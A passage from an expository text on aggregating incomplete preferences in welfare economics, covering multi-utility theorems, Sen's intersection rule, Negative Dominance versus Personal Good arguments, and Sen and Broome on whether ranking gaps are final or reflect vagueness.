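If a preference satisfies a slightly stronger form of continuity and all the other conditions except completeness, we can describe it with a set of utility functions, called a multi-utility representation. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If the set contains only one function, the preference is complete.

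The table shows an example from the same article, with names added. Ann has one utility function. Ben's set contains two utility functions and every weighted average of them.

| | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, first function | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, second function | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ben is sure that z is better than y, but cannot rank x against y. Perhaps x is a move abroad, which he might love or hate. He can still rank some lotteries that involve x. For instance, he prefers an even chance of x or z to getting y for certain, because the lottery is worth 1 under his first function and 0 under his second, while y is worth 0 under both.

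### Society's set of weighted sums

Danan and colleagues allow both individual and social preferences to be incomplete, and keep Harsanyi's Pareto condition. They prove that society's preference then has a multi-utility representation in which every function has the form

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + c

with weights that are not negative and with each uᵢ taken from person i's own set. Society's set can contain many such sums, which may differ in the weights, in the functions drawn from people's sets, or in both. One lottery is socially at least as good as another if all the sums agree.

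We can think of each of Ben's utility functions as belonging to a different possible Ben. If everyone, including every possible Ben, finds p at least as good as q, then society must as well. As in Harsanyi's theorem, this condition leads to weighted sums of all these people's utility functions. Any weighted average of Ben's functions is already in his set, so a sum that includes several possible Bens can be rewritten with one function per person.

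The proof requires a technical condition, which always holds if a finite number of functions can describe each person's preference. Without it, some of society's functions may be limits of weighted sums rather than weighted sums themselves.

A weaker Pareto condition, which applies only when everyone is indifferent, allows society to give one of Ben's functions a positive weight and another a negative weight. In the example, society could add Ann's function to twice Ben's first and subtract his second, which gives values of 4, 1, 1 and 0 for x, y, z and w. It would then prefer an even chance of x or w (worth 2) to an even chance of y or z (worth 1), although Ann is indifferent between the two lotteries and Ben prefers the second.

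If everyone's preferences are complete, each person's set contains only one utility function, so society's sums can differ only in their weights. Society then ranks p at least as high as q if and only if the weighted sum is at least as high for p as for q under every weighting in a convex set. This is Sen's intersection rule, except that a weight may be zero. Sen assumed the rule, but here it follows from Harsanyi's conditions without the requirement that society's preferences be complete.

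The theorem is a better argument for the rule than convenience, but it has the same weak points as Harsanyi's. Someone who rejects independence for society, or who doubts that these utilities measure welfare, can reject the conclusion. The theorem also doesn't help in choosing a bound such as k = 2, because a set with all possible weights satisfies the conditions as well as a set with only one.

Society can also have complete preferences when individuals do not. It then uses a single weighting and a single utility function for each person, and so settles comparisons that people have left open about their own lives.

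### When weights and utilities cannot be separated

We might expect society to choose a set of acceptable weights, take each person's set of utility functions as given, and then consider every combination of the two. Danan and colleagues show that this is not always possible. In their example, society admits only two combinations and the averages of them:

- weights of 3/4 for Ann and 1/4 for Ben, with Ben's first function
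- weights of 1/4 for Ann and 3/4 for Ben, with Ben's second function

Suppose lottery p gives a 40 per cent chance of x and a 60 per cent chance of z, while lottery q gives a 60 per cent chance of y and a 40 per cent chance of w. Ann's expected utility is 0.2 lower under p than under q. Ben's is 1 higher under p if we use his first utility function and 0.2 higher if we use his second. The table shows p's advantage over q for all four combinations.

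| Weights (Ann, Ben) | Ben's first function | Ben's second function |
|---|---|---|
| (3/4, 1/4) | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| (1/4, 3/4) | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Society ranks p above q because p is better by 0.10 under both admitted combinations. If we separated the weights from the utilities, we would also have to admit the combination in the top right, and society would no longer rank the two lotteries.

Linking weights to preferences this way may seem arbitrary, but a society could have a reason for it. Perhaps Ben would dislike moving abroad only because of an illness that would also give him a stronger claim to priority. In cases like this, we cannot describe an evaluator's uncertainty with a range of weights alone.

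Society is also largely free to ignore people's doubts. If Ann and Ben each have the same two utility functions, society may keep one and discard the other. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose preventing this with a further principle that society should not judge p at least as good as q if nobody does. This principle covers cases that the usual Pareto condition does not, such as when some people prefer q and the rest cannot decide.

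If everyone is sure that one particular outcome is better than another, the new principle holds exactly when every combination of individual utility functions appears in at least one of society's weighted sums. Together with the usual Pareto condition, it implies that if everyone has the same set of functions, society must have that set too. A drawback of the principle is that if nobody can rank p against q, society cannot rank them either, even if a decision is urgent.

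### Consistency when preferences change

Each theorem so far has concerned one profile, meaning one list of everyone's preferences, so society could still double Ann's weight when Ben changes his mind about an unrelated matter. The economist Philippe Mongin ruled this out in 1994 by studying rules that assign a social ranking to every profile of utility functions. He added Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, applied to utilities instead of orderings. The same weights must then apply to every profile. If the rule also treats everyone alike, the weights are equal.

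Danan (2021), in *Partial utilitarianism*, extended this approach to people with incomplete preferences and found that it fails. If the rule satisfies Mongin's consistency condition and the Pareto condition for indifference, the social ranking cannot be complete and satisfy independence unless society is indifferent between all options under every profile.

Danan's (2022) talk on the same results, *Partial Utilitarianism*, outlines the proof. Under the other conditions, the ranking of x and y can depend only on the range of each person's possible gains from moving from y to x. Narrowing the ranges also never overturns a judgement that one option is at least as good as the other. Suppose that Ann's gain is between 2 and 3, and Ben's is between −1 and 1. If we widen both ranges to run from −3 to 3, the information about x and y is symmetrical, so a complete ranking must treat them as equally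 good. Narrowing the ranges back to the original ones leaves x and y equally good, although Ann certainly gains. The same argument applies to every pair of options. The argument does not affect Mongin's theorem, because a person with only one utility function has no range to widen.

Trying to replace Ben's set with a single number shows the difficulty. Suppose Ann's utilities for options x, y and z are 0, 4 and 8. Ben may value only x (10, 0, 0), value x and y equally (10, 10, 0), or not care at all (0, 0, 0).

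One approach is to take the midpoint of Ben's range for each pair of options. His gain from y to x is between 0 and 10. The midpoint, 5, exceeds Ann's loss of 4, so x ranks above y. By the same calculation, y ranks above z. But his gain from z to x is also between 0 and 10, and 5 is less than Ann's loss of 8, so z ranks above x and the social ranking is a cycle.

Another approach is to average Ben's three functions, which avoids cycles. It puts y above x because Ben's average gain from y to x is only 3.33. But if we add a fourth function, (10, 0, 5), which differs from the first only in the value of z, his average gain rises to 5 and x ranks above y. The ranking of x and y then depends on how Ben feels about z, which Mongin's condition forbids.

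### Unanimity, the least favourable weighting, or both

Danan's solution is to give up either completeness or full independence. If society gives up completeness and keeps the other conditions (with the full Pareto condition and continuity), it must follow a unanimity rule with a single set of weightings for all profiles. Under this rule, x is at least as good as y if and only if x's weighted total is at least as high as y's for every weighting in the set and every choice of utility functions from people's own sets. Weights and utilities are therefore separate again. A society that admitted the weights (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4) in the earlier example would have to leave p and q unranked.

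To keep society's preferences complete instead, Danan weakens independence and adds an aversion to inequality. Society must then use the worst-case rule from Mononen's model, but take the lowest total over utility functions as well as weightings.

To compare the two rules, suppose that Ann and Ben have complete preferences and that their weights add up to 1, with each between 1/3 and 2/3, which corresponds to k = 2. Option x gives Ann 9 and Ben 3, and option y gives them 6 each. The weighted total for x ranges from 5, when Ann's weight is 1/3, to 7, when it is 2/3. The total for y is always 6. The unanimity rule leaves x and y unranked. Under the least favourable weighting, y is better, because 6 is more than 5.

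Ranking options by their totals under the least favourable weighting requires comparing people's utility levels as well as their gains. Adding 10 to Ben's utility in both options would make the lowest total about 10.3 for x and 9.3 for y, which would reverse their order. It would not change the ranking under the unanimity rule.

It also violates independence in a way that some people would welcome. Let x′ be the mirror image of x, with 3 for Ann and 9 for Ben. Each option has a lowest total of 5, but a coin toss between them gives both people an expected utility of 6, so its lowest total is 6. Independence would make the coin toss only as good as either option. The economist Peter Diamond criticised Harsanyi's theorem in 1967 for ruling out a preference for the coin toss, arguing that it can be fairer to give both people a chance than to favour one of them.

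A two-stage rule combines the two approaches. Society first applies the unanimity rule, then uses the least favourable weighting only for pairs that it leaves unranked. In the example, unanimity does not rank x against y, so the second stage decides in favour of y. Danan derives this rule from two conditions. The second ranking must never contradict the first, and it must place an option that gives everyone the same utility above any alternative, unless the first ranking places the alternative at least as high. Together, these conditions imply that both stages use the same weight set.

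A weaker condition allows the second stage to use a fixed mixture of the lowest and highest totals, as the Hurwicz rule does for uncertain incomes. If the lowest total's share of the mixture is α, x is worth 5α + 7(1 − α) and ranks above y when α is less than a half. The theorems establish only which rules satisfy which conditions, so they don't settle whether worst-case reasoning is a good way to choose.

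RePEc's bibliography of Eric Danan's work lists the 2021 working paper but no journal version. The 2022 talk still includes the paper's impossibility theorem and its two ways of relaxing the conditions.

### Fixing the weights through pairs of people

Danan's theorems allow a set of welfare weights of any size. Baucells and Shapley show how a few exact comparisons can reduce that set to a single weighting. In their model, individuals have complete preferences. Groups may have incomplete preferences but must respect any agreement between their non-overlapping subgroups.

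Suppose there are three people, A, B and C. A and B as a pair have complete preferences that give B's utility twice the weight of A's, and B and C as a pair have complete preferences that give C's utility three times the weight of B's. We know nothing directly about the preferences of A and C as a pair.

The group of three consists of the pair A and B together with C. If the pair and C both prefer an option, the group must prefer it too. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the pair's utility and C's, which keeps the weights of A and B in the ratio 1 to 2. The group also consists of A together with the pair B and C, so the same argument keeps the weights of B and C in the ratio 1 to 3. Only weights in the ratio 1 to 2 to 6 satisfy both requirements. The group's preferences are therefore complete, and one unit for C counts as much as six for A.

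With more people, the compared pairs must link everyone, directly or through others. For n people, n − 1 pairs are enough, so a group of 20 needs only 19 exact comparisons, although it contains 190 pairs. The comparisons could form a chain, or we could compare everyone else with one person.

Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, extend the result from pairs to larger groups that overlap. If A, B and C have complete preferences as a group, and so do C, D and E, then all five do as well. This requires that, for each person, there are two prospects between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not. Without this assumption, the result can fail. In their four-person example, the first two people have complete preferences as a pair and the last three have them as a group, but all four together do not. One person's utility function in this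 example is a combination of the others', so the same social preference can correspond to more than one list of weights.

The main difficulty is finding the pairs. A couple who make all their decisions together may have complete joint preferences, but few other pairs do. An outside evaluator could supply the comparisons, but they would again need to be justified. The pairs could instead consist of people with similar lives, as in Pivato's model of local judgements, but a single missing link could leave much of the ranking incomplete.

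### Without completeness, continuity or expected utility

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, keep independence but drop the other two conditions. This allows for people who regard one good as infinitely more valuable than another. Their example is someone who can compare fame and love only roughly, and who cares about money only as a tiebreaker. She cannot rank one unit of fame against one unit of love, but prefers two units of either to one of the other. Her rough comparison of fame and love is the same as a bound of k = 2, applied within one person's preferences.

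They represent such preferences with lists of numbers (vectors) instead of single numbers. They also strengthen the Pareto conditions. If Ben cannot rank p against q, and everyone else finds p at least as good as q, society must not find p at least as good as q. So if everyone else is indifferent between p and q, society cannot rank them either. For a finite population, social utility is then the sum of everyone's vectors.

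Adding vectors restricts the social ranking much less than adding numbers does, so this result does not give a plain utilitarian sum without comparisons between people. Suppose Ann's utility is u and Ben's is v, and one option ranks at least as high as another when both numbers in its vector are at least as high. If we represent Ann by (2u, u) and Ben by (v, 2v), the sum is (2u + v, u + 2v), which gives the intersection rule with k = 2. If we represent them by (u, 0) and (0, v), the sum is (u, v), which gives the Pareto ranking. The theorem allows both rankings, so it does not determine how comparable Ann and Ben are.

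In their 2020 paper, McCarthy and colleagues drop independence as well, but they assume comparisons between people from the start. They begin with a single ranking of personal prospects, where a prospect gives a probability to each level or kind of welfare a person might have. The ranking may be as incomplete as we like. They then impose three conditions on society:

- The social value of a lottery depends only on the prospect it gives each person.
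- If everyone faces the same prospect and is certain to end up equally well off, society ranks lotteries as the personal ranking does.
- Exchanging people's positions makes no difference, even when this happens only in one part of a lottery.

Any personal ranking of prospects then determines exactly one social ranking. Like Pivato's approximate utilitarian ranking, the social ranking compares lotteries by the prospects they give someone with an equal chance of being each member of society. If a set of utility functions represents the personal ranking, one lottery ranks at least as high as another socially exactly when its expected total utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

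If the personal ranking violates independence, the social ranking need not be a sum at all. McCarthy and colleagues give an example in which the personal ranking is cautious about risk, and compare four distributions of welfare among four people:

| Comparison | First distribution | Second distribution | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others have 1 each | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (5, 0, 1, 1) | First |
| Others have 0 each | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0, 0) | Second |

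In both rows, the first person gains 4, the second loses 1, and the other two are unaffected. Any weighted sum therefore gives the same verdict in both rows. In this example, however, the loss of perfect equality outweighs the gain in the first row but not in the second. The example shows that we can combine incomplete comparisons with a concern for inequality, but we then have to accept that people unaffected by a choice can influence which option is better.

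The three conditions also give a different result in Diamond's case than the least favourable weighting does. They imply that tossing a coin to decide whether Ann or Ben receives a benefit is exactly as good as giving it to Ann, because a person with an equal chance of being Ann or Ben faces the same prospect either way.

Other conditions on lotteries can limit how incomplete a social ranking may be. One example is a principle called Negative Dominance. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears 2024) shows that, in population ethics, this principle reduces a set of critical levels to a single level. A critical level is the level of welfare above which adding a person counts as an improvement.

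## An argument from lotteries against incomplete rankings

When the intersection rule compares lotteries by their expected totals, it can rank a lottery above a guaranteed outcome even though it ranks none of the lottery's possible results above that outcome. The philosophers Harvey Lederman and Christian Tarsney and the economist Dean Spears have used such cases to make a general argument against incomplete rankings.

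### A coin toss between unranked outcomes

Suppose that k = 2 and that Ann and Ben face two lotteries. Lottery p is a coin toss that gives 10 units of welfare to one of them and nothing to the other. Lottery q gives each of them 4.9 units for certain. The table shows the weighted totals, with weights that add up to 1.

| Welfare (Ann, Ben) | Equal weights | Ann's weight doubled | Ben's weight doubled |
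|---|---|---|---|
| p, heads: (10, 0) | 5 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| p, tails: (0, 10) | 5 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| p, expected total | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| q: (4.9, 4.9) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Both results of p are unranked against q, but p itself ranks above q because its expected total is 5 whatever the weights. Ann and Ben would both choose p too, because each expects 5 units from p and only 4.9 from q.

This ranking violates Negative Dominance, a principle that Lederman introduced in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). In its later, slightly weaker form, the principle is that one lottery is not better than another if none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any possible outcome of the other. Neither (10, 0) nor (0, 10) is at least as good as (4.9, 4.9), so p cannot be better than q.

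The principle is hard to dispute if a ranking is complete, because it then means only that p cannot be better than q if every result of p is worse than every result of q. Lederman argues that it is just as plausible for incomplete rankings. Someone who does not care about gambling for its own sake can prefer a lottery only because of its possible results, and p will result in (10, 0) or (0, 10), never their average, (5, 5).

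In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman adds an argument about choice. Suppose an evaluator is permitted to choose any of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4.9, 4.9) when all three are available. It would be odd if the same evaluator were required to choose a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) when the only alternative was (4.9, 4.9).

One could reply that (4.9, 4.9) is not a permissible choice from the three, because no weighting puts it first. Under every weighting, at least one of the other two has a total of 5 or more. Lederman discusses a rule of this kind, due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, but finds it implausible because it would allow choosing (4.9, 4.9) when only one of the other two is available and forbid it only when both are.

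More precise comparisons do not remove the conflict unless they are exact. With k = 1.01, the same problem arises if q gives each person 4.98 units. Moving from q to (10, 0) then brings a gain of 5.02 and a loss of 4.98, and their ratio, about 1.008, is still below k. A similar pair exists for any k above 1.

### Opaque sweetening

Negative Dominance resembles a stronger principle from an older puzzle, "opaque sweetening", which the philosopher Caspar Hare described in 2010. In this puzzle, someone slightly improves a prize, but we don't know which prize it is. We can build an example from (9, 3) and (6, 6), which are unranked when k = 2.

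| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| L | (9, 3) | (6, 6) |
| L⁺ | (6.1, 6.1) | (9.1, 3.1) |

Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the result of L⁺ is unranked against the result of L. Hare considered a principle called Recognition, which permits either choice in such a case. But L⁺ offers an even chance of improved versions of L's two results. If we swapped the results L⁺ gives on heads and tails, it would be better than L however the coin landed, and it is hard to see why the swap should matter.

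The usual reason for choosing L⁺ is stochastic dominance. This principle favours one lottery over another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each standard and a higher chance of reaching some. Here, L⁺ offers an even chance of something at least as good as (9.1, 3.1), while L offers no chance of it. Francis and Gustafsson defend stochastic dominance in these cases in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025).

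Hare also cautiously favoured Prospectism, which recommends L⁺ based only on the probabilities of the possible outcomes. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody (2019) answers the complaint that Prospectism can require an option that could not turn out better than its rival, but argues that the theory faces a worse problem. As Lederman describes this problem, Prospectism may require people with incomplete preferences to choose a lottery that is better in no state and worse in states with a combined probability above one half.

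Negative Dominance does not apply to L and L⁺, because (9.1, 3.1) is better than (9, 3), even though these results occur on different sides of the coin. We can therefore accept both Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance, which Lederman proves are consistent. But anyone who accepts Recognition should also accept Negative Dominance, because if no result of one lottery is at least as good as any result of the other, then its result on each side of the coin is not at least as good as the other's result on that side.

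### When each person has a better prospect

The comparison of p with q depends on expected values, and an egalitarian might prefer q because it guarantees equality. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) gives an argument that needs neither expected utility nor a particular attitude to risk. It combines Negative Dominance with a principle called Personal Good, which applies stochastic dominance to each person separately. A lottery is better for society if it improves somebody's prospect in this sense and leaves everyone else's chances the same.

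We can apply their argument to partial comparability by adding a second pair of people, Cleo and Dan. The first lottery gives (9, 3) to one pair and (6, 6) to the other, with a coin toss determining which pair gets which. The second lottery gives both pairs (9, 3) on heads and (6, 6) on tails, with an extra 0.1 for Ann on heads.

| | First lottery, heads | First lottery, tails | Second lottery, heads | Second lottery, tails |
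|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 6 | 9.1 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Cleo | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Dan | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Ben, Cleo and Dan have the same chances in both lotteries, and Ann's are better in the second. Personal Good therefore implies that the second lottery is better. But with k = 2, neither result of the second lottery is at least as good as either result of the first. If both coins land heads, for example, Ann and Cleo do better in the second lottery by a total of 3.1, which is less than twice Dan's loss of 3. Negative Dominance therefore implies that the second lottery is not better.

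Tarsney and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It covers any two distributions of welfare that are unranked whatever happens to everyone else and that stay unranked after a small enough improvement. Under Sen's rule, any strictly unranked pair meets both conditions. It meets the first because people whose welfare does not change drop out of the weighted sums, and the second because a small change in one person's welfare changes the totals only slightly.

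The argument also applies to people who cannot rank their own possible lives, such as an artist's life and a banker's. In one lottery, a coin toss decides which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In a second lottery, both become artists or both become bankers, and one of them gets a small bonus if they are artists. The bonus improves that person's prospect, but again no result of one lottery can be ranked against any result of the other.

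### Populations of different sizes

Lederman and colleagues show how these principles restrict comparisons between populations of different sizes. They begin without Negative Dominance and assume that:

- the social ranking has an expected multi-utility representation;
- Personal Good holds whenever each possible person has the same chance of existing in both lotteries;
- society can rank any two distributions of welfare among the same people;
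- three basic axioms hold for certain outcomes: a Pareto condition, continuity, and anonymity, which makes two populations equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare.

These assumptions hold exactly when society evaluates a population of n people by

f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ) − nc

and ranks one lottery at least as high as another when its expected value is at least as high for every c in some set. Here f is a continuous, increasing function that is the same for everyone, and c is the critical level measured on the scale of f.

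Suppose f leaves welfare unchanged and c can be anything from 0 to 2. Then adding a person with welfare 3 is an improvement, but adding a person with welfare 1 leaves the two populations unranked. The range of critical levels thus has much the same role as the range of weights in Sen's model.

Even without Negative Dominance, the theorem excludes rules that rank populations by average welfare. Such rules let the value of adding a person depend on how well off unaffected people are. Given expected multi-utility, this dependence conflicts with Personal Good.

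The next table shows why adding Negative Dominance reduces the set to a single critical level. A dash stands for a person who does not exist.

| | First lottery, heads | First lottery, tails | Second lottery, heads | Second lottery, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | – | 1.1 | – |
| Cleo | – | 1 | 1.1 | – |

Ann is certain to exist in both lotteries, while Ben and Cleo each have an even chance of existing. The second lottery is better according to Personal Good, because it gives Ben and Cleo slightly better lives if they exist. But it results in a population of either three people or one, and neither can be ranked against the first lottery's possible populations of two. The value of the population of three minus that of either population of two is 1.2 − c. For the population of one, the difference is c − 1. Each difference can be positive or negative, depending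 on c, but their average is 0.1 for every c. The second lottery is therefore better overall, contrary to Negative Dominance.

With Negative Dominance, Lederman and colleagues no longer need to assume that society can rank distributions among the same people, because they can derive this by a construction like the one with two pairs. Negative Dominance and their other axioms together imply that the ranking is complete, both for populations of equal size and for populations of different sizes.

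This theorem applies to an evaluator who treats everyone alike but is unsure how much inequality matters, such as one whose range of ε leaves (3, 4, 6) and (2, 4, 9) unranked. It does not apply directly to Sen's rule, because that rule violates anonymity. Anonymity makes (9, 3) and (3, 9) equally good, but a set of personal weights leaves them unranked for any k above 1. The argument in *Share the Sugar* does not use anonymity, so it also applies to Sen's rule.

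### Which principle to give up

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears draw different conclusions from their own results. Spears takes them as an argument against incompleteness, Lederman rejects Negative Dominance, and Tarsney rejects Personal Good.

For users of the intersection rule, the most obvious principle to reject is Negative Dominance. In the first example, at least one result of p beats q under every weighting, but which one depends on the weights. Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker principle that allows for this, on which one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some result of the first is better than some result of the second. The intersection rule satisfies this principle whenever one lottery has a higher expected total than another under every weighting, because the first lottery's average can be higher only if at least one of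 its results has a higher total than some result of the second.

This reply is convincing if the range of weights reflects ignorance of the one correct weighting. In that case, one of p's results is truly better than q, unless we are wrong about the range itself, and we can know that p is better without knowing which of its results is better than q. The true ranking is complete and does not violate Negative Dominance.

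The reply has less force if no weighting is correct. Lederman points out that many people who accept incomplete preferences also believe betterness itself is incomplete. They cannot explain the preference for p by appealing to an unknown fact about which result is better. They could say instead that what matters is each person's good, and that the social ranking of outcomes is only a summary that leaves something out. Tarsney and colleagues find this a plausible reason for committed individualists to reject Negative Dominance. It would also require them to reject Recognition, which several defenders of incompleteness have used as a basis for their theories of choice.

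Giving up Personal Good means accepting that a lottery might not be better even though it improves one person's prospects and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Egalitarians already have a reason to accept this if they care about equality in the final outcome as well as equality of chances. But that concern does not explain the case of the artist and the banker. The lottery with the bonus gives both people the same kind of life, and we could make it perfectly equal by removing the bonus and slightly worsening an outcome of the other lottery instead.

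Another objection to Personal Good is that a chance may not be a benefit in itself, because people gain nothing from how their lives might have gone. Ralf Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, also told Tarsney and colleagues that he would reject Personal Good.

Personal Good and Negative Dominance also conflict for complete rankings if a lottery has infinitely many possible outcomes. In an example from *Share the Sugar*, the first state contains one person, with a welfare of −1. In the second, that person has +1 and two new people have −1. In the third, all three have +1 and four new people have −1, and so on. Total welfare is −1 in every state. But if the first state has a probability of one third and each later state is two-thirds as likely as the one before, each person, if they exist, has a two-thirds chance of +1.

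Reversing all the signs gives a lottery whose total is always +1, but in which each person has only a one-third chance of +1. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better, but ranking outcomes by total welfare and accepting Negative Dominance implies that it is not. So if we rank outcomes by total welfare, at least one of Personal Good and Negative Dominance has exceptions, which makes it less of a drawback to reject that principle in finite cases too.

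Dropping independence is another possibility, but it works only in some cases. Lederman imagines a collector who cannot decide whether to exchange two marbles for four matchsticks, or whether to exchange two matchsticks for four marbles. The collector values each extra marble or matchstick as much as the last and is neutral about risk. Suppose a die roll gives the collector equal chances of gaining four matchsticks, losing four matchsticks, gaining four marbles and losing four marbles. By independence, this gamble is exactly as good as the status quo.

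Adding four marbles to the result that loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the result that loses marbles, makes the die better than the status quo. Two of its results now bring four marbles, with an average loss of two matchsticks, and the other two bring four matchsticks, with an average loss of two marbles. The improved die is therefore as good as a coin toss between the two exchanges, so the collector must prefer the coin toss to the status quo, despite preferring neither exchange to the status quo.

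To avoid this conclusion, Lederman develops a theory without independence, in which a coin toss is worth its expected value if one result is at least as good as the other, but need not be if the results are unranked. An evaluator could use this theory to deny that p is better than q. It would not help against the argument about the two pairs of people, which does not use independence.

If we keep both Negative Dominance and Personal Good for finite lotteries, we have to give up incompleteness. In Sen's model, this means choosing one exact weighting, with no more evidence for it than before. We could not easily hold that outcomes without risk are completely ranked but lotteries are not, because Tarsney and colleagues show that Personal Good, together with stochastic dominance, transitivity and a mild assumption about replacing one group of people with another, extends a complete ranking of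 outcomes to all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities.

Lederman doubts that the argument is strong enough to justify this step. The value of a bundle of dollar bills depends only on how many there are, while the value of a casino gamble may vary with a person's attitude to risk or be inexact, so difficulties in comparing gambles are no evidence about the value of the bills. Similarly, friendship and happiness make a life better, but expected friendship and happiness may be good only in a different and less basic sense. Tarsney and colleagues also acknowledge that it seems backwards to settle whether an artist's life is better than a banker's by appealing to principles about lotteries.

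## Whether a gap in the ranking is final or provisional

The intersection rule's preference for a coin toss over a certain outcome is easier to defend if one weighting is correct but unknown than if no weighting is correct. The same distinction matters for every unranked pair. Sen calls a gap in a ranking "tentative" if more information or thought might close it, and "assertive" if the conclusion is that the pair cannot be ranked.

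### Tentative and assertive gaps

In *Reason and Justice* (2016), Sen illustrates a tentative gap with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved to death between two haystacks. Sen thinks it more likely that one haystack was larger or tastier but the donkey could not work out which, although people often assume that the two were equally good.

Sen's example of an assertive gap is about Ashraf, an opponent of terrorism who can prevent only one of two attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anybody, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After thinking as hard as possible, Ashraf may conclude that saving Nineveh is not at least as good as saving the thousand people, and that the reverse is also false. No question about the pair is then left open. Ashraf can still rank other pairs, such as the loss of Nineveh and the destruction of all of Syria.

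The lack of a common unit does not explain the gap. As Sen points out, someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose between them without measuring both on one scale.

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen argues that a theory of justice needs room for both final and provisional gaps. Provisional gaps may result from limited knowledge or from calculations too complex to finish, and they can last a long time. Sen noted in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that people may also have to choose before they have finished judging.

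A gap in the ranking can be permanent even when one option is better. If minds differ in susceptibility in a way that nobody can ever discover, as Jevons thought possible, we will never be able to tell which option in some pairs is better, just as the donkey could not tell which haystack was better.

### One weight set with two meanings

A single weight set can represent either kind of gap. In the earlier example, k = 2, and a move from s to y gives A a gain of 3 and B a loss of 2. The ratio of B's weight to A's, r, can be anything from 0.5 to 2. The total is higher for y if r is below 1.5, and higher for s if r is above 1.5.

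Suppose first that one value of r is correct and that the range contains the candidates for it. Then one of the two options is better, unless r is exactly 1.5. A study that narrowed the range to between 0.8 and 1.3 would show that y is better.

Now suppose the range is the full truth about how A's gains compare with B's. Then neither option is at least as good as the other, and an evaluator who narrowed the range would be discarding weightings as reasonable as the ones that remained. Sen adds that a theory with assertive gaps is open to revision, so somebody might still find a reason to exclude a weighting. Excluding it would correct the theory, whereas the study only adds missing information.

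The intersection rule ranks the same pairs whether the range of welfare weights reflects limited evidence or latitude over moral priorities, so the evaluator has to state separately which it reflects. It can reflect both, if better evidence would narrow the range but some latitude over moral priorities would remain.

### Broome's case for vagueness

The philosopher John Broome doubts that there are any assertive gaps. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he distinguishes "hard" from "soft" cases. In a hard case, it is definite that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. In a soft case, it is vague which option is better, or whether they are equally good, just as it can be vague whether a reddish orange is redder than a certain purple. He argues that comparisons of goodness are only ever soft.

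His account uses supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness. We can make a vague word precise in several acceptable ways, called sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true under every sharpening.

The weight set fits this account well if we treat each weighting as a sharpening of "better". The intersection rule then gives the judgements that are definitely true. Although "y is better than s" is neither definitely true nor definitely false, "either one of y and s is better or they are equally good" is definitely true because it holds under every weighting.

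Broome originally ruled out hard cases with a "collapsing principle". Suppose it is definitely false that y is better than x, but not definitely false that x is better than y. According to the principle, x is then definitely better than y. The idea is that x already has a higher standing than y, which should be enough to make it better.

This principle rules out assertive gaps with vague edges. Suppose that the weight set is the full truth, but its bound k is vague and could be anything from 1.8 to 2.2. If Ann gains 4 units from a change and Ben loses 2, the change is better if k is at most 2, and the pair is unranked if k is higher. The status quo is definitely not better in either case. By the collapsing principle, the change is therefore definitely better, which contradicts the assumption that it is vague whether the change is better. An assertive gap would need an exact bound, and it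 is hard to see what could make k exactly 2 rather than 1.99.

Elson (2014), in *Borderline cases and the collapsing principle*, showed that the principle leads to contradictions. In an example that Broome repeats, Elson prefers to holiday in large countries but does not otherwise care about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, while France might be better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, and therefore definitely large. Applied to France and China, the principle implies that France is definitely not large.

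Broome accepts this counterexample but considers it contrived, and thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, finds an ordinary case in population ethics. If the range of critical levels has a vague upper edge, adding a person whose welfare is at that edge definitely does not make things worse, but it can be vague whether it makes them better or leaves the two populations unranked. The example with a vague k has the same structure. Assertive gaps with vague edges therefore seem coherent.

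Broome has two further arguments. One is that comparisons change gradually. If Ben loses 2 units, the case for a change grows stronger as Ann's gain rises from 1.5 to 3.5. If the gap is vague, the growing number of sharpenings that favour the change can explain this. If it is hard, all these changes seem to have the same status. Broome regards this argument as inconclusive, since something else might account for the gradation.

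The other argument uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France who must either stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French in Britain. Suppose he turns down a fairly safe route one day and accepts a more dangerous one the next. He ends up with a worse route than the one he refused. If the gaps are hard, it is difficult to say what he did wrong. If they are vague, then under every sharpening either the safe route was better than staying, or staying was better than the dangerous route. One of his choices was therefore definitely wrong, although there may be no answer to which one.

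This explanation requires only that, in each pair, one option is better or the two are equally good. An unknown correct weighting would also guarantee this, so the student's case does not favour vagueness over ignorance.

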